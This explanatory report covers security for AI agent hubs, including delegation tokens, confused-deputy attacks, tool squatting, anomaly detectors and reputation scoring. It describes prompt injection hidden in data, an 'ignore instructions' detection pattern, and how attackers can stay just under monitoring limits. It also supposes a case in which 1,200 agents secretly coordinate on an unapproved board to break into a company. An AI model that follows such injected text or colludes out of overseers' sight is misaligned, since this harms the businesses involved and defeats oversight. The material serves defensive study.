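| Factory to purchasing agent | Request quotes, pay deposits up to 2,000 dollars in total | 18:00 |
| Purchasing agent to helper | Request quotes | 15:10 |

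The helper presents both tokens. The enforcement point checks that the factory signed one and the purchasing agent signed the other, and then allows only what both permit. If P₀ is the set of actions the factory permitted and P₁ to Pₙ are the sets in the later tokens, the last agent in the chain may do only what lies in

P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap of two sets, so each link can remove rights but never add them. If the helper writes "pay deposits" into a token for a second helper, the addition has no effect because the first helper's token lacks that right. A hidden instruction in a catalogue could still make the helper misreport a price, but it couldn't make the helper pay.

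Narrowing does not by itself protect a shared budget. The purchasing agent could give four helpers tokens for 2,000 dollars each. Each helper would stay within the original limit, but together they could spend 8,000 dollars. To prevent this, the payment service has to count all their spending toward the factory's single running total.

According to NIST, people commonly give an agent their own password instead of using delegation, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, linked to whoever operates them.

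OAuth already lets an application exchange one token for another, but Huang and colleagues argue that this suits short chains of delegation. In their example, a user asks a planning agent for financial advice, and the agent starts one helper for market data and another for tax. If the tax helper opens records it shouldn't, OAuth leaves no clear record of who passed on which right. South and colleagues address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). According to Nguyen and Husain, the proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect so that a user can give an agent limited, revocable authority with a clear chain of accountability. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development. These tokens carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of calls and are meant to help narrow that authorisation at each step.

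### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that has been persuaded to use its rights for someone who lacks them. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to read the factory's old invoices to compare prices. A new supplier's agent writes that it could make a better offer if it saw the last five invoices from competitors. If the purchasing agent sends them, the supplier gets confidential prices, even though the database only received a valid request from an agent with the right to make it.

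One defence is to record on whose behalf an agent is acting and refuse actions that party couldn't take itself. Nguyen and Husain tested a simple version in a simulated network of universities. In one attack, one university's agent told another's to mark a student as graduated in its own records. In a sample run without defences, the receiving agent saved the change. With ATI switched on, a rule in ordinary code detected that the request had started at a different organisation and blocked the write. Over the whole test, the share of such attacks that failed rose from 16% to 71%. The rule works only when the agent makes the specific database call it checks for.

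The invoice case is harder because reading invoices is a normal part of the purchasing agent's job. The system would have to detect that invoice data was about to go into a message to a supplier. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* covers NIST's October 2026 design principles. It lists four measures that have to work together against a confused deputy: delegation, least privilege (no more rights than the task needs), separate policies, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

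Any check outside the language model, like the factory's payment limit, holds no matter how persuasive a message is. Models are much less consistent. When Nguyen and Husain hid an instruction in a student's notes, two of the five models they tested never resisted it, and another resisted it 93% of the time. A hub can't choose which model each member uses, so it can't rely on the model to refuse.

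But an outside check only stops actions that break a rule. Adding all of ATI's blocking checks barely changed the average success against hidden instructions, which went from 51% to 52%. The attack instructed the agent to include certain words in its answer, which no access rule prohibited. Similarly, a line hidden in a supplier's quote could get the purchasing agent to choose the worst filters, and the payment would pass if it stayed within the budget.

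Rules can also miss the action they are meant to catch. ATI blocks repeat transactions, but it recognises them by the transaction number, which some models left out. The share of repeat attacks that failed still rose from 15% to 75%. In another attack, an agent combined a student's private data from two offices. Legitimate tasks do this too, so ATI flags such requests for later review without blocking them.

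### How long a blocked agent can continue

Suppose the hub decides to suspend an agent just after giving it a 15-minute token, and the services on the network check only the token's signature and expiry time. The agent sends 20 requests a second:

15 minutes × 60 seconds × 20 requests = 18,000 requests

All 18,000 could succeed after the block. If the block comes at a random moment in the token's life, an average of 9,000 would succeed. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the number but require more renewals, and to stop the agent at once, the hub has to check every request online. The load for a network of 10,000 equally busy agents would be as follows.

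| Method | Requests that can succeed after a block | Renewals or checks for the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token | Up to 18,000 | About 11 a second |
| 1-minute token | Up to 1,200 | About 167 a second |
| Online check of each request | Only those already approved | 200,000 a second |

The checks take little computing time. All of ATI's checks for one request took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, mostly for verifying signatures. But Nguyen and Husain ran everything in a single process, so this excludes network time. If a message to the hub and back takes 20 milliseconds (an assumed figure), the wait is more than a hundred times as long as the computation. Even that is short compared with a model call, which usually takes seconds. The larger problems are the volume of checks and the dependence on the hub. If the hub doesn't answer, a service has to either turn away every agent or risk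 letting a blocked one in. Online checks also show the hub when each agent uses each service.

The hub could instead notify services only when something changes. Huang and colleagues propose a "global logout", in which a central authority marks the agent's session as terminated in a shared database and can also message the gateways. Each gateway then closes its own connection with the agent. This addresses a weakness they see in ordinary OAuth, where cancelling a token at the issuer doesn't guarantee that every service ends the session it opened with that token. The delay in cutting off the agent then depends on how soon the last gateway gets the notice. The hub also has to cancel any tokens the blocked agent gave its helpers, or the helpers can keep using them.

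Limiting what a token allows reduces the harm it can do while it remains valid. Huang and colleagues' sample 15-minute credential covers one action by one tool, on one input file, for one job. A daily cap also helps. The sample policy in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) allows 1,000 requests a day to a text summariser. If the summariser counts the requests, a blocked agent gets at most 1,000 through that day, even if its token stays valid long enough for 18,000. For the factory, it would make sense to accept a valid token for price enquiries but check online before each payment.

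### Tool squatting and the registry

All these rules depend on the agent asking for the right tool. In tool squatting, an attacker registers a false tool or misrepresents a real one so that agents will use it. Narajala and colleagues describe an insider who edits the description of a company's sales-data tool to claim that it also sends a copy of the data to an outside backup service, which the attacker controls. The tool's code hasn't changed, but an agent that reads the description may take this for a normal step and send the data there itself.

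Their answer is a registry in which only an administrator can add agents and tools. An agent that wants to use the text summariser goes through these steps:

1. It logs in and asks the registry for permission to run the tool.
2. The registry confirms that the agent is registered and that the tool is on its list of allowed tools.
3. The access service evaluates the policy, including the daily limit, the permitted hours and the minimum trust score.
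4. If the request passes, the credential service issues a temporary credential for that tool.
5. The agent uses the credential, which soon expires, and the registry logs each step.

The trust score in step 3 rates the tool's software on whether the version is current, whether its components have known security holes, and how reliably the maker has fixed earlier ones. The sample entry gives the summariser 92, on a scale that could run from 0 to 100. A tool can have up-to-date software and a high score and still steal data.

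The design relies heavily on the administrator. Narajala and colleagues assume the administrator is trusted, yet their other example of an attack involves a rogue administrator who registers a fake code scanner. They suggest a review by two people, which would make this attack harder. Approving every tool by hand would also be slow on an open hub. The paper outlines a prototype but leaves attack tests and the formula for the trust score to future work. It also sets aside squatting through A2A, so it doesn't work out a defence against a false supplier who publishes an Agent Card.

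### Two designs for many organisations

A registry with one administrator suits a single company better than a network of competing companies. Huang and colleagues start from zero trust, under which no request is allowed merely because it comes from a familiar network or because an earlier request was harmless. Agents carry decentralised identifiers and signed credentials, which the decision point checks for each request.

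In the paper's worked example, a risk-analysis agent asks for a company's quarterly sales summaries. The policy refuses requests by default. To get the data, the agent needs credentials for its role, its skill in sales analysis and its compliance with financial rules, and it must request exactly the permitted table. The policy also checks that the agent's identity document lists a suitable database tool, but this check adds little protection if the agent's operator can edit the document. The paper offers an architecture with sample code and a published demonstration kit for agent IDs, which show how the parts would fit together but not how many attacks they would stop.

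Nguyen and Husain measured this for ATI. In ATI, each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which issues certificates only to that organisation's agents. Two organisations that want to work together exchange their authorities' public keys, and there is no central authority. An attacker who breaks into Northfield's authority can create false Northfield agents but not false factory agents. The organisation that receives a request checks the sender's certificate, confirms that its own agent runs the approved model, tools and instructions, and applies its rules to each database call.

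The simulation contained eight organisations, but the attack tests used only two. Nguyen and Husain ran 14 attacks, normally 75 times each, with five models and five wordings. A panel of AI models judged the results. The average share of attacks that failed rose from 43% without defences to 84% with all the blocking checks. For three attacks, they measured only the results without defences and with the check that should stop the attack, and inferred the other values. For the other 11 attacks, which they measured in full, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%).

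These averages depend on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose. ATI stopped every attempt to swap an agent's model or alter its instructions, because it has a check for those changes, but instructions hidden in data succeeded about half the time. Several of the models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, so newer ones might refuse more attacks on their own. Four of the five judges were also models under test. The results are good evidence that fixed checks stop the violations they test for, but they don't predict how safe a real hub would be.

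Pairwise key exchange also becomes laborious on a large network. Eight organisations need 28 exchanges to connect every pair, and 1,000 need 499,500. A hub could keep a shared list of accepted authorities, but its owner would have the same power as the owner of AgentDID's list of trusted issuers. The three designs compare as follows.

| Design | Who vouches for agents | Evidence | Not yet built or specified |
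|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of Narajala and colleagues | A central administrator | Outline of a prototype | Trust-score formula, attack tests |
| Framework of Huang and colleagues | Issuers that the policy accepts | Worked examples | Most of the framework beyond the agent ID kit |
| ATI of Nguyen and Husain | Each organisation's certificate authority | Simulated attacks | Delegation tokens, distribution of revocations, hardware attestation |

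### NIST's work on agents

NIST is trying to turn existing standards into practical guidance for agents. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose using OAuth, OpenID Connect and other established standards. They also ask the public how to handle delegation and how to limit an agent's rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

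In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, Booth (2026) set out ten design principles in a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes are high, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet all ten.

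The final product will be a practice guide with examples built in a NIST laboratory from commercially available technology. In November 2026 the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments, and NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had yet to publish a draft project description. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) The February plan limits the first phase to agents inside organisations, where the owner has more control, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The factory would therefore get help with restricting its own purchasing agent sooner than with judging the four unfamiliar suppliers.

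## How can a hub notice that an agent is behaving unusually?

An agent can do harm with actions that the access rules allow. Suppose a thief steals Northfield's private key, logs in as its sales agent and writes to every buyer on the hub, asking for deposits to a new bank account. The rules allow a supplier's agent to send messages and ask for deposits, and the signatures are valid, so the hub doesn't block the messages. But the hub can notice that the agent is now writing to hundreds of strangers, when it used to send about 40 messages an hour, mostly to regular customers.

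An anomaly detector is software that compares an agent's behaviour with an expected pattern and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. An alarm doesn't prove harm, since Northfield's real agent might also write to hundreds of strangers if the company had just opened a branch abroad. If a supplier has cheated since its first day, there is no record of honest behaviour to compare its current behaviour with.

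### What a hub can observe

| Signal | What it could reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | A stolen account sending out payment demands | A seasonal sale |
| Refused requests | An agent testing how far its permissions go | A faulty software update |
| New contacts | Fraud aimed at strangers | A supplier entering a new market |
| Message size | Someone copying out a customer database | A catalogue with pictures |
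| Task outcomes | A seller that takes deposits and leaves orders unfinished | A strike at a warehouse |
| Content | Hidden instructions or requests for passwords | A security firm quoting an attack as a warning |

If agents use end-to-end encryption, the hub cannot read message content but still has the first four signals, which come from metadata and its own log of refusals. It can then track task outcomes only if agents report them.

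Detectors use these signals in different ways. A fixed rule sets one limit for every agent, such as eight messages in ten seconds. The rule is easy for operators to understand, but a wholesaler with thousands of customers might exceed the limit every morning. A statistical baseline compares each agent with its own past, so the wholesaler gets a higher limit than Northfield. Graph-based detectors also consider which agents write to which others, and language models can read and judge the messages.

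### A baseline worked out hour by hour

A common baseline is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which the hub updates every hour:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)

Here x_t is the number of messages in hour t, z_t is the running average, and λ is the weight of the latest hour. With λ = 0.2, the latest hour counts for 20%, the one before for 16%, the one before that for 12.8%, and so on.

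Suppose Northfield's agent normally sends 40 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of 10. The running average varies less than the hourly counts. If the counts are independent of each other, its standard deviation is

10 × √(λ / (2 − λ)) = 10 × √(0.2 / 1.8) ≈ 3.3

A common limit is three standard deviations above the mean, which gives 50 messages an hour. When the thief takes over, the agent sends 65 messages an hour, which exceeds the limit.

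| Hour | Messages | Running average | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 40 | No |
| 1 | 65 | 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 40 = 45 | No |
| 2 | 65 | 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 45 = 49 | No |
| 3 | 65 | 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 49 = 52.2 | Yes |

A simpler method checks each hour separately. Its limit would be 40 + 3 × 10 = 70, so an agent could send 65 messages every hour indefinitely without triggering an alarm. However, this check would catch a single hour with 80 messages, which would raise the running average only to 48. A hub can run both checks because they need almost no computation.

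A larger λ reacts faster to big jumps but misses small ones. With λ = 0.5, the limit rises to about 57 and the jump to 65 triggers an alarm in the second hour. A lasting rise to 55 would stay below that limit, but would trigger an alarm in the fifth hour with λ = 0.2. Real traffic varies between day and night, so the hub would need separate baselines for different times of the week.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using baselines to detect when an operator secretly swaps an agent's model. It mentions EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) charts as one possible way to set limits, but its worked example uses a simpler limit of three standard deviations on response times. The agent normally answers in 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, so the tolerance is 45 milliseconds either way. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an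 alert, while one of 230 would not. An earlier example in the paper treats 220 milliseconds as suspicious, although that is within the tolerance.

The paper also proves that the method detects a swapped model, but the proof assumes that the swap moves at least one monitored measurement past its limit. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who stays within every limit would escape detection. They report no experiment, so it is unclear how often a real swap would change response times enough to notice.

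### Sentinel Agents

Message counts would also miss a thief who keeps to Northfield's usual 40 messages an hour. To catch him, the hub may have to check what the messages contain. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, assign this job to dedicated programs called Sentinel Agents, which report suspicious messages to a Coordinator Agent. The Coordinator Agent sets policy and decides how to respond. Gosmar and Dahl argue that having every operator monitor separately would be expensive and inconsistent, and that no single agent can observe the whole conversation.

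A Sentinel that works as a gateway can stop an attack before delivery, but it delays all traffic. A Sentinel can also run beside a single agent and check only that agent's messages. In the prototype, the Sentinel receives a copy of every message. This causes no delay, but the recipient may act on a harmful message before the Sentinel raises an alarm. After a severe alarm, the Coordinator quarantines the sender, and its relay drops the sender's further messages.

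The prototype combines three detectors. The first uses four text patterns to catch phrases such as "ignore" followed by "instructions". The second checks behaviour for bursts, repeated probing and odd message lengths. The third uses a language model to give each message a risk score in five categories, and any score over a fixed threshold raises an alarm.

For the test, Gosmar and Dahl had another language model write 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. The attacks included prompt injection, data theft, invented facts, misuse of tools and false identities. Many of the harmless messages were deliberately tricky, for example quoting an attack to discuss it.

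| Detector | Attacks detected (of 500) | False alarms (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B (language model) | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 12B, text patterns and behaviour check | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B (language model) | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B, text patterns and behaviour check | 276 | 58 |

Gemma detected 83.8% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 11.4% of the harmless messages. The text patterns caught only easy attacks, partly because an attack's difficulty level depended largely on whether it contained the phrases the patterns match. Adding the simpler detectors to Gemma produced more false alarms without catching more attacks, but adding them to Qwen caught 59 more attacks.

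Much of Qwen's weakness came from its threshold. Gosmar and Dahl used half of the messages to choose a lower one, which raised detection in the other half from 40% to 69% and false alarms from 1.6% to 4.1%. A hub would need to tune each model's threshold on the hub's own traffic and repeat this whenever it changes the model.

Gemma also often got the type of attack wrong. It flagged 44 of the 50 false identities but put only 8 in the right category, which matters if the hub responds to a stolen identity differently from a prompt injection.

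Almost all of these messages stood alone, so the behaviour check had little conversation history to use. A second test left out the language models and used 100 longer conversations. The check caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones, but it also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones, including every one in which an agent had a good reason to repeat a question. For example, it could flag a factory's agent for asking every hour whether an order of filters has shipped.

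Gemma took an average of 9.47 seconds to check a message on a laptop, so it could check about 380 messages an hour. A hub with 100,000 agents that each send 40 messages an hour would need more than 10,000 such laptops to check everything. Faster hardware would reduce that number, but a hub will probably want to use a language model on only some messages. Using the two most precise text patterns to classify the clear cases didn't worsen Gemma's results, but it avoided fewer than 9% of the model calls.

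The test is useful because it counts false alarms on harmless messages that are difficult to classify. But a language model wrote all the messages, and attacks written by people may be harder for another language model to recognise. Gosmar and Dahl also didn't test collusion, although detecting it is one of their main arguments for monitoring the whole network.

### Detectors based on the communication graph

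Graph-based detectors represent each agent as a point and each communication link as a line between two points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, analyse the graph after every round of a conversation:

1. The software converts each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
2. A neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that wrote to it. Repeating this step brings in information from agents further away.
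3. The network estimates the probability that each agent is under attack.
4. The software cuts the outgoing links of the agents that it considers compromised.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. Some agents were meant to spread wrong answers to quiz questions, while others had malicious tools or false information in their memory. With G-Safeguard, the success rate of prompt injection fell by about 21 to 22 percentage points on two sets of questions. The success rate fell by about 13 points for tool attacks and 16 points for false memories.

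A new hub has few labelled attacks to learn from, and future attackers may use different methods. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its detector only on normal conversations. It creates artificial anomalies by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some agents, and the detector learns to group the normal agents together and keep the altered ones apart. The detector then scores each agent by the negative of its average similarity to all agents in the group, so the least typical agent gets the highest anomaly score.

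Comparing agents with one another can fail when the attackers are in the majority. Suppose one dishonest seller runs three of the four supplier agents. Their similarity to one another is 1, and their similarity to the honest fourth agent is 0.2. Including its similarity to itself, each of the seller's agents has an average similarity of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.8. The honest agent's average is (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.4, so it looks like the abnormal one.

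G-Safeguard and BlindGuard react only after a compromised agent has written something. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict a message's effects before delivery. One neural network simulates how the message would spread through the group, and a second, trained only on normal conversations, tries to reconstruct the result. A large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The software then blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it, so the agents can keep working together.

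Shi and colleagues compared SAIGuard with earlier detectors on four kinds of attack, usually in groups of eight agents with three attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Training data | All four attacks | False memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.6% | 51.2% |
| BlindGuard | Normal conversations | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | 17.4% | 39.7% |
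| SAIGuard | Normal conversations | 5.4% | 3.4% |

SAIGuard was trained without examples of attacks, so its result is encouraging for detecting unfamiliar ones. But the comparison comes from SAIGuard's developers, some of whom also built BlindGuard, and it uses attacks from standard research collections. SAIGuard also needs information such as each agent's role, memory, tools and past interactions. A company may have all this for its own agents, but a hub that connects strangers' agents doesn't.

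*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) presents AcMAS, a detector that needs even deeper access because it examines the internal activity of the agents' language models while they work. On attacks whose wording looks harmless, AcMAS achieved an F1 score of 0.94, against 0.72 for graph-based methods. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are right, and its maximum is 1. When agents didn't take turns in a fixed order, AcMAS's lead grew to 0.55. Agents on a hub can write at any time, so graph-based methods may perform poorly there too. But operators are unlikely to let a hub inspect their models, and many may be unable to because they only rent them.

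*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detection methods on agents that solve chains of puzzles. The correct answers are known, so software can label every wrong step. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random wrong step a higher score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5.

With fully labelled training data, G-Safeguard scored 0.83 and XGBoost, a general method that uses features such as message length, scored 0.88. The best method trained only on normal steps scored 0.70, and language models given no examples scored only 0.54 to 0.60. The errors to be detected were honest mistakes, so the scores don't measure how well the methods catch attackers. But they help explain why Gemma did so much better in Gosmar and Dahl's test. A demand for a password is suspicious in itself, whereas a wrong result or an inflated quote can look reasonable.

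### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if malicious agents are rare. Suppose 100 of a hub's 100,000 agents are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 95 malicious agents and 999 honest ones.

| | Malicious agents | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 999 |

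Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

Research tests rarely show this problem because they contain so many attacks. In one of SAIGuard's tests, the detector caught 99% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If three in eight tested messages were attacks, matching the three attacks in a group of eight agents, these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 1%. With the same detection and false alarm rates, only about 9% of alarms on the hub above would be correct.

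Checking agents more often produces more false alarms. If a detector checks every agent once an hour, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 21% of honest agents would be falsely flagged at least once on a given day.

A second check can help a lot if it uses different evidence. Suppose the first detector measures message rates, and the hub then checks the 1,094 flagged agents' new contacts with a test that has the same error rates. About 90 malicious and 10 honest agents would fail both, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be right. This assumes the two tests make independent mistakes, but a product launch could easily set off both because it brings more messages and more new contacts at once.

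The first alarm therefore justifies a closer look or a short hold on large payments, but not a ban.

### Drift, patience and groups

Honest behaviour changes as firms grow, seasons pass and operators install new models. A baseline from January may produce constant false alarms by June, so the hub has to update it. But an attacker can exploit the updates. Suppose the hub recalculates Northfield's mean every week and sets the limit 10 messages an hour above it. An attacker who adds five messages an hour each week never reaches the limit, yet after 12 weeks the rate has risen from 40 messages an hour to 100. The hub can make this harder by also keeping an older baseline and asking the operator to explain large long-term changes.

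An even more cautious attacker sends 49 messages an hour from the start. The running average approaches 49 and, apart from chance variation, never reaches 50. This allows nine extra messages an hour, or 216 a day. Ramil and colleagues point out that observing an agent for a short period produces more false alarms, but observing it for longer gives an attacker more time.

A group can hide in the same way, but its combined traffic may reveal it. Suppose 50 agents each send 45 messages an hour, when each normally sends 40 with a standard deviation of 10. No single agent stands out, because each is only half a standard deviation above its mean. Together they send 2,250 messages, against a normal total of 2,000. If the agents usually vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is

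10 × √50 ≈ 71

The total is therefore about 3.5 standard deviations above normal, enough for an alarm.

The hub has to know which 50 agents' activity to add up. That is easy if the agents share a registered operator, but a careful attacker will register them under several. If the hub instead searches through thousands of possible groups, some will look suspicious by chance.

In a small demonstration of the problem, Shi and colleagues attacked one agent in a group of six and measured how much the agents' internal states changed. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the group's combined state changed by 52%. The way they calculated these changes may partly explain the gap. If the combined state is an average, the agents' normal states may largely cancel out, which would make even a small change look large in comparison.

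### Agents that communicate outside the hub

Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents that are meant to work in isolation from one another. The agents find an unapproved message board, where they exchange 70,000 messages and files and coordinate a break-in at another company.

The exchange averages about 58 messages and files per agent, fewer than Northfield's sales agent sends in two hours, so a limit on each agent's message rate might miss it. A simpler rule would be to flag any message between agents that are supposed to be isolated. That would work only if someone monitors the channel they use, and a detector on the approved channels would not record activity on the board.

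A hub also cannot see what agents do outside it. Two agents that meet there can exchange addresses and continue by email or in a shared document. If the four filter suppliers agree on their prices elsewhere, the hub receives four quotes that look ordinary. Over time it may notice that their prices always rise together, but honest suppliers' prices also do this when materials become more expensive. The hub depends on operators' logs and on reports from affected agents and companies to detect anything that leaves no trace in its own traffic.

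## How is a reputation score computed, and how can it be gamed?

A supplier's customers know things that the hub's traffic doesn't show, such as whether the filters arrived and fitted. A reputation score turns customers' reports into a number that other agents can check before dealing with that supplier.

The score has to predict a specific outcome. The factory wants to know how likely Northfield is to deliver a 1,400-dollar order on time, while a hospital might accept a late delivery but care more about hygiene certificates. The size of the deal matters too, because a seller can earn praise on forty 10-dollar orders and then vanish with one large deposit. The hub has to choose which outcomes count as good for each kind of deal. It must also decide whether to give everyone the same public score or give each asker a personal score based on whom they already trust.

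### The beta score and whitewashing

Suppose every deal with Northfield goes well with the same unknown probability q. Before any reports come in, the hub treats all values of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A record of g good and b bad reports then makes each value of q more or less plausible in proportion to

q^g × (1 − q)^b

Statisticians call the resulting curve a beta distribution. Its average is the best estimate of the chance that the next deal goes well:

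score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

With 18 good and 2 bad reports, Northfield scores 19/22, or 0.86. The formula adds one good and one bad report to every agent's count, so an agent without any reports scores 0.50. A supplier with five good reports and no bad ones also scores 0.86, with only a quarter as many reports as Northfield, so the hub should show the number of reports next to the score.

The formula counts every report equally, which makes it easy to cheat. If Northfield invents 100 satisfied customers, its score rises to 119/122, or 0.98.

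An even easier option for a bad supplier is to register again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. A supplier with 2 good and 18 bad reports scores 3/22, or 0.14, but registering again returns it to 0.50. This means no score below the starting score will last, because any supplier that has one can do better by leaving and coming back.

The hub can remove the temptation by lowering the starting score. Suppose it treats every agent as if it had begun with one good and nine bad reports, so that the score becomes (g + 1) / (g + b + 10). The bad supplier now scores 3/30, or 0.10, the same as a new name. But an honest newcomer also starts at 0.10 and needs eight good deals in a row to reach 0.50.

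### Why newcomers end up paying

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that this loss is hard to avoid. In each round of its model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of new players joins.

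If players can't change names, punishing a cheater in the next round is enough to keep everyone cooperating. If they can change names freely, a cheater can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer. In theory, the players could still prevent cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single typing error or malicious player would end cooperation across the whole network.

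What remains is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Established players exploit newcomers often enough that cheating and starting again doesn't pay. The average result per player and round is

1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leaves each round, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen.

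Newcomers without a reputation also get worse terms on real websites. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when two strangers trade playing cards online, the one without a reputation sends his card first. Similarly, a new filter supplier on a hub might have to ship before it gets paid.

The loss grows with turnover, reaching about 14% if a quarter of the players leave each round. Many agents run for only a few minutes, so if a hub gave each agent its own reputation, almost all of them would be newcomers. It makes more sense to attach the reputation to the operator, who stays longer.

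### Reports that honest customers withhold

Even genuine customers don't always report what happened. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, which they apparently avoided for fear of getting some in return. One buyer told them that after a mix-up the seller sent him a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to post a negative comment.

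A hub could pay for reports, but it usually can't check them, and paying customers only when their reports agree can make matters worse by encouraging false reports. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives an example in which half of the products are good and satisfy 85% of buyers, while the other half satisfy 45%. After a bad experience, a buyer can work out that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the hub rewards agreement, the disappointed buyer therefore has an incentive to report "good".

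The peer-prediction method corrects this by turning each report into a forecast of what another buyer will report. In the example, a "good" report becomes a forecast of a 71% chance that the other buyer is satisfied, and a "bad" report becomes a forecast of a 54% chance. The hub pays for the forecast's accuracy, using a rule under which a buyer's expected payment is highest when the forecast matches his true belief. The disappointed buyer believes the chance is 54%, so he expects to earn the most by reporting "bad".

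This helps with honest but reluctant customers, but not against a group that has agreed on its answers, because everybody reporting "good" every time is also an equilibrium, as Loiseau notes. If Northfield controlled 100 fake customers, the hub would pay them for their false reports.

### EigenTrust: weighting reports by the reporter's standing

The invented customers would do less damage if the hub gave little weight to reports from agents that nobody trusts. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, developed a way to do this for file-sharing networks, where users kept downloading fake files. It works as follows:

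1. Each agent i subtracts its bad experiences with agent j from its good ones. A negative result counts as zero.
2. The algorithm divides these numbers by their sum, so that agent i has exactly one unit of trust to hand out. The share that goes to j is c_ij. Nobody can gain influence by reporting a million good deals.
3. The designers pick a few pre-trusted members. If there are m of them, p_i is 1/m for each of them and 0 for everyone else.
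4. The algorithm repeatedly updates every agent's score t_i:

t_i(new) = (1 − a) × (c_1i t_1 + c_2i t_2 + … + c_ni t_n) + a × p_i

Here a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The part in brackets adds up the other agents' ratings of agent i, each weighted by the rater's current score. The last part gives some trust back to the pre-trusted members in each round. Without it, a group of agents that give high ratings only to each other could absorb trust from outside and never pass any back out.

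Take three agents: the factory, which is the only pre-trusted member, Northfield, and a second imaginary supplier called Eastgate. The factory has had 9 good deals and 1 bad one with Northfield, and 3 good and 1 bad with Eastgate. The differences are 8 and 2, so it gives Northfield 0.8 of its trust and Eastgate 0.2. The two suppliers also trade with each other and with the factory, and each splits its trust equally between the other two agents. With a = 0.2, the update rules are:

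- Factory = 0.8 × (0.5 × Northfield + 0.5 × Eastgate) + 0.2
- Northfield = 0.8 × (0.8 × Factory + 0.5 × Eastgate)
- Eastgate = 0.8 × (0.2 × Factory + 0.5 × Northfield)

| Round | Factory | Northfield | Eastgate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Final values | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

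The scores always add up to 1, so they rank agents against each other but don't show whether any of them is good in absolute terms. The factory also gives the same score of zero to an agent it has had only bad deals with as to one it has never dealt with.

Kamvar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated network with 63 honest members, three of them pre-trusted. They added malicious members who worked independently and made up as much as 70% of the network. With EigenTrust, only about 10% of downloads were fake, mostly because honest users sometimes shared bad files by mistake, for example after failing to delete a fake they had downloaded. In their system, members compute one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote. The researchers assumed in the test that this process worked, but a coordinated group with over 40% of the members could corrupt it. On a hub, the owner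 would compute the scores, which removes this weakness but requires everyone to trust the owner to compute them correctly.

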